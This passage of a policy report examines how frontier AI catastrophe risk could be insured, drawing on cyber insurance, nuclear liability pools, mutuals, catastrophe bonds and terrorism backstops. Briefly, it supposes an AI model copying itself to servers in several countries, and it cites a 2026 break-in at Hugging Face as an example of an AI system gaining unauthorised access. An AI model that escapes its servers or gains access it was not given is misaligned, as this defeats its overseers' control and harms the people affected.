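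The closest published figures for AI come from cyber insurance. In 2019 Guy Carpenter and CyberCube ran 23 scenarios for the American market. Guy Carpenter's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) estimates that a long outage at a leading cloud provider would cost $14.3 billion, and that lost business income would make up 92 per cent of the insured cost. It puts total insured losses from cyber catastrophes at $14.6 billion in a 1-in-100 year and $16.1 billion in a 1-in-200 year. These figures are old, and businesses now depend far more on cloud services. An outage at a large technology provider in November 2025 caused an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion of losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

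Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce American economic output by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. This is a rough illustration based partly on research on cyberattacks, and an insurer could not use it to set a price.

### Why capital makes correlated risks expensive

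An insurer must be able to pay its claims in a bad year, so it holds capital, which is investors' money beyond what it expects to pay out. European rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Policyholders' premiums include a 10 per cent return to investors on this capital, as the heating company's did.

| 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss | Independent losses | All fail together |
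|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total loss in a 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed above expected losses | $9 million | $990 million |
| Cost of that capital per policy | $900 | $99,000 |
| **Premium before expenses** | **$10,900** | **$109,000** |

The correlation makes the premium ten times higher even though the expected loss has not changed. Few businesses would pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million.

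The 1-in-200 standard can also miss rarer losses. If the shared failure has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, it barely affects the 1-in-200 loss, so an insurer could meet the standard with about $9 million of capital. If the failure then happened, the insurer would owe $1 billion and could pay roughly two cents of each dollar owed. Insurers can therefore be judgment-proof too, and one that ignores the shared failure can charge lower premiums than a competitor that holds capital against it.

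The cost of an insurer's capital may affect a frontier developer's premium more than the probability of a disaster does. A $10 billion policy with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of paying out has an expected loss of $10 million a year. If the insurer held $10 billion of capital for this policy alone, that capital would cost $1 billion a year. A global reinsurer could charge less, because the same capital can also back policies covering Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, which are unlikely to strike in the same year as an AI disaster. If that cut the capital charge by nine-tenths, the premium would be $110 million before expenses. If the developer then reduced the chance of a disaster to 1 in 10,000, the premium would fall by only about 8 per cent, to $101 million.

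An insurer can use the same capital to back policies against several kinds of disaster only if the disasters are unrelated. Insurers are among the world's largest investors, so an AI catastrophe that also caused a stock market crash would reduce their capital just as the claims arrived.

### How much private insurers could pay

Insurers now control the risk of many claims from one cause mainly by excluding failures of upstream models and capping AI policies at tens of millions of dollars. AI Central's *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims.

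Trout and colleagues think that total losses in the low tens of billions of dollars from a single catastrophe would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay. As a rule of thumb, they expect insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. For comparison, they estimate American losses from the 11 September 2001 attacks at roughly $150 billion in today's money.

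Insurers can pay more than the $50 billion threshold for some risks, and have paid more than $100 billion for natural disasters in each of several recent years. But those losses came from many separate storms, floods and fires, and insurers had collected premiums for them over decades. Worldwide premiums for cyber insurance, the nearest equivalent to AI cover, were only about $15 billion in 2025, according to Uddagiri's *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*. At that rate, a $50 billion cyber loss would use up more than three years of premiums.

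Reinsurance spreads a large loss but can also concentrate it. Beazley, a big cyber insurer, has bought more than $1 billion of protection against cyber losses that hit many customers at once, as Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* reports. Cyber insurers as a group pass about half their premiums to reinsurers. If ten insurers each limit their exposure to one model provider but buy protection from the same reinsurer, the reinsurer faces the combined risk. (Pools, catastrophe bonds and government backstops could bring in more money.)

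### Six tests of insurability

Leung and colleagues use six criteria, condensed from an older list, to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk. They scored chatbots' invented answers and businesses' reliance on a few models, but not a biological attack, so the last column is this report's judgement based on the same criteria.

| Criterion | Faulty chatbot | Failure at a model provider | AI-assisted biological attack |
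|---|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes | Yes | Partly, since an attacker chooses when and where |
| Insurers can estimate its likelihood and cost | Yes | Partly | No |
| Losses are independent | Yes | No | No |
| The largest possible loss is bounded | Yes | No | No |
| Customers can afford a premium that insurers would accept | Yes | No | No |
| No deliberate act or serious moral hazard | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the attack is deliberate but the developer did not intend it |

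The chatbot's perfect score is too high if the fault lies in the model. When the heating company's chatbot gives dangerous advice because the company stored an outdated manual, other policyholders are unaffected. But if a faulty model update caused the advice, other companies' chatbots may be giving similar advice, and the case belongs in the second column.

Leung and colleagues may be too harsh on one point in the provider's score. They treat the largest possible loss as unbounded because the number of businesses using each model keeps growing. But an insurer can stop selling policies, and 1,000 policies with $1 million limits can cost it at most $1 billion plus legal fees. The insurer's main difficulty is the cost of holding that much capital, which is why the coverage fails the affordability test.

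Policy limits could also make a small part of the biological risk insurable. An insurer that sold $500 million of liability cover to each of six developers could lose at most $3 billion, even if an attack did $1 trillion of damage. It would still have to guess how likely an attack was and whether courts would hold a developer liable for a criminal's actions. If they did not, liability insurers would pay only for the developer's defence, while life, health and business insurers could face enormous claims from the same event.

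### Can insurers price rare disasters?

Trout examines how well insurers price catastrophic losses from nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. How well they do depends partly on whether they foresaw that kind of loss. An insurer that knows reactors can melt down can try to estimate how often this will happen, but it doesn't charge for a kind of disaster it has never imagined.

Nuclear accidents are the best example of insurers successfully handling catastrophic risk. Their early 1-in-400 estimate was roughly right, and as safety improved after the Three Mile Island accident, they passed less of the risk to reinsurers. But they never had to price the full cost of a meltdown. When the American programme began in 1957, private insurers provided only $60 million in coverage per plant, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

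Insurers knew about the danger of terrorism but not its possible scale. Before September 2001, most American commercial property policies covered terrorism at no extra charge, although a bomb had damaged the World Trade Center in 1993. Insurers had not planned for an attack that produced huge property, aviation, life and workers' compensation claims at once. After the September 11 attacks, they withdrew cover so abruptly that major construction projects stalled and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in.

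Insurers foresaw pandemics and mostly avoided covering them. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the drafters of standard American property policies wrote an exclusion for losses caused by viruses. Other insurers left their wording vague, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that many small businesses' policies covered losses from the COVID-19 pandemic, so those insurers had to pay for a risk they had not priced. In 2018 Munich Re and the broker Marsh had begun offering cover for income lost in an epidemic, but few customers bought it before COVID-19. Frontier developers might likewise decline expensive cover for a disaster they think unlikely, even if the price is correct.

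Cyberattacks are the closest comparison to AI, and insurers' record on them is poor. The NotPetya malware cost insurers more than $3 billion, mostly through silent coverage, according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*. Insurers had foreseen ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, but not how quickly it would grow. Annual insured losses rose from $500 million in 2019 to between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, and insurers raised prices sharply in the early 2020s. Competition has since pushed prices down, and Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) records a fourth consecutive year of falling rates, even as the threat changes quickly.

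Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own, could make attacks more frequent again. CyberCube reviewed its own models after Mythos appeared. Its *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* gives a 10 per cent chance that cyber insurers' claims will exceed their plans by 20 per cent of premiums. On $15 billion of premiums, that would be an extra $3 billion. Insurers could survive a loss of that size, but no cyberattack has yet tested their estimates for a much larger one. Mican's *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* explains that Moody's checks its models against smaller events, such as cloud outages. Those checks can show whether a model correctly predicts which businesses lose money and why, but not whether a $50 billion attack will happen once a century or once a millennium.

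Frontier AI has the nuclear industry's potential for disaster but changes at least as fast as cybercrime. Insurers have already foreseen a failed model update and an AI-assisted biological attack, so they can exclude these risks, limit their cover or try to price them. They may not have foreseen what millions of interacting agents could do. A broad liability policy might cover such a loss even though the insurer never charged for it, as property policies once covered terrorism. A policy that covers only listed risks would protect the insurer but leave the developer without cover for unforeseen disasters.

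## Pools, mutual insurers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Private insurers could probably pay for an AI catastrophe that cost a few tens of billions of dollars. Developers, investors or taxpayers would have to pay for anything beyond that. One arrangement would have a pool of insurers pay first, then a mutual insurer owned by the developers, then investors in catastrophe bonds, and finally the government. American nuclear power companies have a similar arrangement, but without the bonds.

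### How the United States pays for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owner of a nuclear power station liable for all the damage a reactor accident does to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. In return, the act limits what the owner can owe. Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, so victims depend on the act for compensation.

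The first $500 million comes from insurance that the owner must buy for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of American insurers and reinsurers that share the risk. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. They owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion for the 95 reactors in the scheme. They pay nothing towards this layer until an accident happens, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If that is not enough, they pay a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, which brings the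 total available, including the site's own insurance, to about $16.3 billion. Congress then decides whether victims should receive more, but the act does not specify a source for that money.

| Source of money | $10 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($165.9 million per reactor) |
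| Left for Congress to decide | Nothing | $3.7 billion |

After the $10 billion accident, a company that owned 20 reactors would owe $2 billion. The owners would pay $24.7 million per reactor a year, which would take just over four years, so some victims might have to wait. A federal court would also have to approve a plan for whom to pay first, because the claims would use up more than 15 per cent of the fund.

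The owner at fault would pay the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else. Equal shares therefore do little to punish a careless owner, but they give the other owners a reason to watch it. The blogger aashishreddy thinks this is partly why the industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Reactor owners have never had to make these payments. The largest claims followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when the insurers had $140 million available and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. They quickly gave evacuated families cash for living expenses. Trout and colleagues note that the scheme has earned the government a modest profit, but that is easy when no accident has been large enough to require public money.

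Damages from a severe nuclear accident might exceed the compensation available under the US Price-Anderson Act. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, since reactor owners would pay a separate assessment for each of the three reactors. Critics call the limit a subsidy because nuclear companies do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the act assures victims a source of money, and that they might wait longer for it under ordinary tort law.

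### Why AI would be harder

Reactor designs change slowly, and physics limits how they can fail. A reactor holds a known amount of fuel in a known place, so engineers can estimate the worst release and count the people who live nearby. It is much harder to estimate the maximum damage from an AI model that helps someone make a pathogen or copies itself to servers in several countries.

Victims of a nuclear accident also know which reactor leaked. If a criminal used two developers' models to plan an attack and a third company's agent to carry it out, an AI scheme would need a rule for deciding which of the companies were responsible. Aashishreddy suggests transparency requirements, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and legal presumptions to help establish responsibility.

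The nuclear scheme also relies on licensing. Every commercial reactor needs a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes insurance a condition of having one. The United States has no equivalent licence for AI developers. The government used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models, but those controls do not require a developer to insure itself or to pay for a rival's accident. Nor would they make a foreign developer contribute if its freely available model caused the damage. An international convention pools countries' money for nuclear accidents, but it would add only about $57 million after an accident in the United States.

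Congress would also have to decide how to set each developer's payment. Price-Anderson charges by the reactor, and even that needs special rules for small reactors. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one reactor, which cuts its maximum payment from $995.6 million to $165.9 million. If every AI developer paid the same amount, Google could easily afford a charge that would ruin a start-up. Charging by revenue might take more from a careful company with many customers than from a reckless one with few.

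The largest developers are very rich, which gives them an advantage over reactor owners. If five of them each promised $20 billion, they would provide $100 billion, about six times as much as the nuclear scheme. But they would have to pay after a disaster that might have turned customers and investors against all of them, whereas a power company can usually keep selling electricity from its other plants after an accident at one.

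### An insurer that the developers own

A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who contribute regularly to a fund. If claims exceed the fund, the mutual can require them to pay more through a "call". Trout and colleagues consider a mutual a promising way to insure frontier developers, because traditional insurers cannot provide most of the money, but they would still involve insurers and reinsurers for their expertise. The mutual could also pay for shared safety research that individual developers tend to neglect.

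One model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by American nuclear companies. Reactor owners must have at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site to pay for stabilising and decontaminating it after an accident, and NEIL is currently the only provider of this insurance. Trout reports that NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. An AI mutual could similarly require its members to follow the rules of the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

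However, NEIL mainly covers its members' own property, while an AI mutual would pay people outside its membership. A power company wants NEIL to pay promptly so that it can clean up its plant. AI developers might prefer their mutual to fight victims' claims, because each payment could lead to all of them having to contribute more money.

Shipowners' mutuals are a closer precedent because they cover liability to other people. British shipowners founded the first of these "protection and indemnity clubs" in 1855, after a new law exposed them to liabilities that insurers did not want to cover (Afroze, 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A single club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs share the cost above that. They jointly buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion and have agreed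 to share any excess, up to a total of about $9 billion.

Each club has a board of shipowners, who leave daily business to professional managers. A club can charge an unsafe member more or refuse to cover it. Refusal is a serious threat because nearly all major oil ports require this insurance. CSIS describes how the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports in 2012 by denying the insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude. An AI mutual would have similar power only if governments, cloud companies or large customers refused to deal with uninsured developers.

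Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer. Each contributes $400 million a year and promises to pay up to $4 billion more if the mutual calls for it. After five years without a claim, and ignoring interest, the mutual has $10 billion and can call for another $20 billion. If one member then causes $30 billion of damage and goes bankrupt, the mutual can't collect that member's $4 billion, so it has only $26 billion for the victims. If the same flaw bankrupts two members, the mutual has $22 billion.

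A small membership does give each developer more reason to prevent its own accidents and to inspect the other members than the owner of a single nuclear reactor has. If all five members remain solvent, each bears a fifth of the cost of any member's accident through its past contributions and its call. The reactor owner would bear only about 1 per cent of the nuclear industry's shared payments.

But five members are too few to spread the risk well, particularly if they could all suffer the same failure. This table uses the formula in the previous section to give the standard deviation of each member's share of losses as a percentage of what it would be without a pool, assuming that members face equal risks.

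| Members | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 95 | 10% | 71% |

Frontier developers use similar training methods, hire one another's staff and may share undiscovered weaknesses, so their losses would probably be correlated. In that case, even adding 90 members to the mutual would not make losses much more predictable. The mutual would still make developers save money for victims and commit them to paying more.

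Afroze proposes much larger pools, one for each industry, that would include both the businesses that use AI and the companies that supply it. Membership would be compulsory above a certain level of use, such as 10,000 AI hiring decisions a year. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a careless member. This could work well for biased hiring or mistaken medical advice. It would be less useful in a catastrophe, because thousands of members might rely on the same few models.

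Members would have to agree on how to allocate votes. If votes depended on contributions and Google paid half the total, Google could block any rule it disliked. If each company had one vote, the three smallest contributors could outvote the two largest and impose costs on them. Members might also inspect one another leniently, since each would expect to be inspected too, or use inspections to slow down a rival.

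Trout and colleagues think a mutual could be independent enough to check any single member. But a mutual with only five members would lose a fifth of its contributions by expelling one, so the threat of expulsion might not be credible. Independent directors could set contributions and decide on expulsions, but the members would still have to appoint those directors.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing on safety rules and helping to set one another's costs. American law partly exempts the business of insurance where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts, and a mutual that refused to insure a rival developer might be accused of one. Afroze wants legislators to grant AI pools qualified immunity, and says shipping clubs have long had such protection. Even so, the European Commission investigated the clubs' agreements, and closed its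 inquiry in 2012 without finding a breach.

### Selling the risk to investors

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026), by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, proposes that frontier developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to raise money for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the investors' money, known as collateral, in safe assets. Investors would receive a yearly payment, or coupon, typically the interest on those assets plus a "spread" that the developer pays for protection.

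The investors would get their money back when the bond matured, unless an event had met the bond's definition of a catastrophe, known as the trigger. In that case, some or all of their money would go towards paying claims. Because the money would already be set aside, the developer's bankruptcy would not stop the payment. If the contract sent the money directly to victims, the developer's other creditors could not take a share.

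This security is expensive. Suppose investors put up $10 billion and the developer pays a spread of 5 per cent, or $500 million a year. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that investors lose everything, their expected loss is $10 million a year, so the developer pays 50 times the expected loss. The global reinsurer in the previous section could charge $110 million before expenses for the same amount of cover, because its capital also backed other policies. The bond investors' $10 billion cannot back other policies, because it has to remain in the separate company.

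Reti and Weil expect an even higher price. They suggest this formula:

Spread = expected loss + (expected loss × risk multiple)

The expected loss is a percentage of the collateral. The risk multiple is the extra return investors demand, expressed as a multiple of the expected loss, and it has historically been between about 2 and 5 for catastrophe bonds. For AI, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a spread of 10 to 14 per cent. A developer would pay $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year for $10 billion of protection.

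Reti and Weil propose starting with much less. Five developers each spending about $10 million a year could together pay for $350 million to $500 million of protection. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even that would be small compared with the roughly $240 billion that Anthropic has. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

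The price of a bond could show how dangerous investors think a developer is, but it would be hard to interpret. A 5 per cent spread implies that investors expect to lose 1 per cent a year if the risk multiple is 4, but only 0.1 per cent if it is 49. Nobody can tell from the price alone whether investors think a catastrophe is likely or are just very unsure.

Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they did not understand the contract. Changes in price would probably be more informative. If the spread on one developer's bond rose from 5 to 8 per cent when that developer released a new model, and its rivals' spreads stayed the same, investors would probably be worried about that model.

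**Incentives.** Like insurance, catastrophe bonds create moral hazard, so Reti and Weil would link the spread to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Suppose a precaution halves the risk in the example, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, and the spread falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The developer would save $250 million a year, although the investors' expected loss would fall by only $5 million.

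That saving may be justified. If the catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the precaution prevents $250 million of expected harm a year, most of which the bond does not cover. But such a large saving would also give a developer a strong reason to improve its score without improving its safety. The index would depend on the same imperfect tests that insurers use.

A catastrophe bond has to define precisely what triggers it. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how differently they could work.

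| Trigger | Main advantage | Main drawback | Would it have paid for the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Matches what the developer owes | Victims may wait years | Not without a judgment |
| A measured event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access | Fast | May pay when there is little harm, or miss a real disaster | Possibly, despite little known damage |
| Total AI losses across the industry | No dispute about which company was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures | No, because the losses were too small |

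Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two. A measured event would move the money into a protected account, and the company would pay it out after a court confirmed liability. This would protect the money but not get it to victims any sooner.

**Inside information.** A developer knows much more about its unreleased models than investors do. It might be most eager to sell bonds when its own tests looked worst, and investors who suspected this would demand a higher spread. A developer could also sell a three-year bond and then release a far more dangerous model in the second year. The contract could list the models it covers, or adjust the spread after each release, but someone would have to examine every new model. Employees who had seen bad test results could illegally trade the bonds before the results became public.

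Reti and Weil would require developers to publish information about their risks and submit to outside audits. Trout and colleagues agree that such measures are necessary, and conclude that catastrophe bonds cannot replace underwriting, auditing and safety standards.

Investors also like ordinary catastrophe bonds because a hurricane rarely affects the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause AI companies' shares to fall, so investors who owned both those shares and AI catastrophe bonds would lose money on both. Reti and Weil point out that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but the cost would make the bonds less attractive.

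### What terrorism insurance shows about public cover

Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress then passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government promises to share the cost of a large attack. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

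The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism and insured losses from such acts exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government then pays 80 per cent of its remaining losses. Suppose only one insurer has claims, which total $3 billion, and its relevant premiums are $5 billion. The insurer pays the first $1 billion and 20 per cent of the other $2 billion, or $1.4 billion in total, and the government pays the remaining $1.6 billion.

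The Treasury would have to recover 140 per cent of its payment, or $2.24 billion, through a surcharge on commercial insurance. For very large attacks, it might have to recover only part of what it paid, or nothing. Neither the government nor the insurers have to pay for insured losses above $100 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The programme has never had to pay, so nobody knows how well it would work after an attack. It has helped to keep terrorism insurance widely available, and between 60 and 80 per cent of businesses buy this cover. Congress has reduced the government's share of the risk over time, and GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 2020 that the market had remained stable as insurers took on more. But GAO also found that some insurers were unsure which losses counted towards the $200 million threshold and the $100 billion ceiling. Similar uncertainty about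 AI losses could delay payments to victims.

Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The surcharge might repay taxpayers after a moderate attack. But careful and careless businesses would both pay it, so it would not give anyone a reason to improve security.

Free public cover could have a similar effect on AI developers. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with its 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, has to pay only the first $20 billion and the government covers the rest free. The $300 million precaution that halves the risk would then save the developer only $100 million a year, so the developer would not buy it. If the government charged the expected cost of its share, the fee would be $800 million without the precaution and $400 million with it. The precaution would then save the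 developer $500 million in total, so the developer would buy it.

Penalties can also encourage care. The Department of Energy covers contractors at its nuclear sites for up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules. The contractors' employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly and wilfully breaking them.

The terrorism programme would not cover an AI accident, but it might cover an attack in which terrorists used AI. The government reimburses insurers only for claims they have paid, so it might pay nothing if the victims' policies excluded AI or biological weapons.

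### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for private insurance.

A government agency would estimate how much various disasters would cost, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely they were. If the experts put the chance that a training run would lead to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million; at 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion.

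The survey would include developers, who know most about their models but would save money by understating the risk. Trout therefore suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts give their own answer and predict how other experts will answer, and they earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 25 per cent of them will call a risk high but 40 per cent do, those who called it high earn a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so an honest answer should earn the most on average if most of the other experts are honest too.

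Trout would also ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The developer could then gain nothing by understating the risk, but it could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the risk. Relying mostly on independent experts would limit this problem. The government would fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers.

The method rewards honest opinions, which may still be wrong. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day, but experts on AI catastrophes may never find out whether 1 in 10,000 was a better estimate than 1 in 1,000. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. The fee might also do little to reward good safeguards. One of Trout's sample questions asks about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so a careful developer and a careless one could pay the same fee if they used the same amount. The early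 nuclear programme had this problem because it based fees on a plant's maximum power and gave owners no discount for operating safely.

Trout wants to spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers:

Total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If one developer gives $100 million to a project, the government adds nothing under the formula. If four developers give $25 million each, the government adds $300 million, for a total of $400 million. Developers would therefore have a reason to support research that helped all of them. They might also split one contribution among several companies to get more public money, so the government would need to check for fraud.

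No government could compensate people for human extinction, and perhaps no government could do so for a disaster that destroyed much of its economy. For those risks, the programme would work only as a tax that discouraged dangerous training.

### A layered backstop for AI

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. Its illustrative figures are about $500 million in private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay only after the industry fund ran out. CSIS also recommends licensing private inspectors for AI, a policy promoted by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the research.

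Suppose an AI catastrophe costs $50 billion, and five developers have each promised $4 billion to the industry fund.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Five developers | $20 billion |
| Government | $29.5 billion |

If the developer at fault went bankrupt, the fund would be $4 billion short. The law would have to specify whether the other developers, the government or the victims bear that loss.

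CSIS also recommends that Congress define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. About $1.4 billion depended on whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the parties did not settle until January 2024.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs this kind of help. They argue that fears about AI's insurability are exaggerated or unfounded, and that a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. The government would indeed spend nothing in that case, but it would still carry the risk. A free promise to cover a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $30 billion loss is worth $30 million a year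 to the companies it protects, even if the disaster never happens.

CSIS recommends waiting for better data on AI incidents before setting up the backstop. The data would help the government set the threshold and a fair price, but a catastrophe might happen before the backstop exists. Congress would then have to design a rescue in a hurry, as it did for airlines in 2001.

Britain's terrorism scheme, Pool Re, shows that a government can charge for a backstop. Insurers set it up with the government in 1993, after Provisional IRA bombings had driven reinsurers out of the market. Insurers pay premiums into a shared fund, which pays the Treasury to guarantee claims the fund can't afford. Since 2018, Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism.

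Congress does not appear to be considering a similar programme for AI catastrophes, although it is close to renewing the terrorism programme, which expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for a certified attack from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The Senate passed a different version on 28 September, and the two chambers still have to agree on one text, according to Hemenway (2026), *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*.

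CSIS reports that China's government has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier to buy, and is building a national risk reserve through state-controlled insurers and provincial trials. The main aim is to help businesses adopt AI faster, so the reserve may do more for companies that use AI than for victims of a catastrophe caused by a frontier developer.

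## Whether insurance makes developers safer, and whether it should be compulsory

An insurer can inspect its customers, set conditions on their cover and charge riskier ones more, which may prevent accidents. But insurance also makes accidents cheaper for the customer, who then has less reason to prevent them. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's checks, conditions and prices outweigh this moral hazard. Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect".

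The baseline is what the developer would have done without insurance. In the earlier example, a $300 million precaution halves a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. This table shows whether two developers would buy the precaution, assuming each can insure the whole loss for a premium equal to the expected damage.

| Developer's assets | Without insurance | Insured, with a lower premium for taking the precaution | Insured, with the same premium either way |
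|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | No, it saves only $100 million | Yes, it saves $500 million | No, it saves nothing |
| $100 billion | Yes, it saves $500 million | Yes, it saves $500 million | No, it saves nothing |

Insurance makes the poorer developer safer if the insurer can recognise the precaution and reward it, and makes the richer developer more dangerous if the insurer can't. It makes no difference to safety in the other two cases.

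### Can insurers act as regulators?

In a well-known paper, *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers do much of what regulators do, since both have to work out how often harm occurs and which precautions are worth their cost. An insurer may also have better information than a government agency, and it loses money when it misjudges these questions.

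Insurers have reason to reduce their customers' risks, even though those risks create demand for insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. Safer customers also let it offer lower premiums and win business from competitors, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also study insurance law, accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but think this is much less common than proponents suggest. Most of what insurers do merely limits the moral hazard that insurance creates. A deductible, for example, makes a company bear part of a loss that it would have borne in full without insurance. Competition also discourages insurers from paying for safety improvements. If one insurer spends $1 million making a customer safer, a competitor that spent nothing can offer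 that customer a lower premium the next year.

Trout thinks each side is right about different industries. Insurance can improve safety only where companies otherwise take too little care, as frontier developers may do because of competition, overconfidence or limited assets. There is more room for improvement when the victims are strangers to the company.

The insurer must also have good reason to make the effort. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers know their customers' business better than general ones, and most of the best-known successes involve mutuals. An insurer with most of the market can keep more of the benefit of its safety research, because it covers most of the companies that the research makes safer.

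But a liability insurer can also save money by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout cites research showing that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on avoiding lawsuits, which does not necessarily make the workplace fairer. Under a negligence rule, a dominant insurer might even resist better safety standards, because if one developer adopted a new safeguard, courts might expect it of the others, and the insurer would have to pay more claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer gains less by keeping the industry's standards low.

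### Studies with a comparison group

The most detailed evidence comes from American petrol stations. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to have cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that typically charged about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition. A fuel tax paid for most of the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made station owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

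Private insurers charged according to risk. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent after a leak. Another refused to insure a typical system from 1975, which had bare steel tanks and no corrosion protection.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states using records of about 236,000 tanks.

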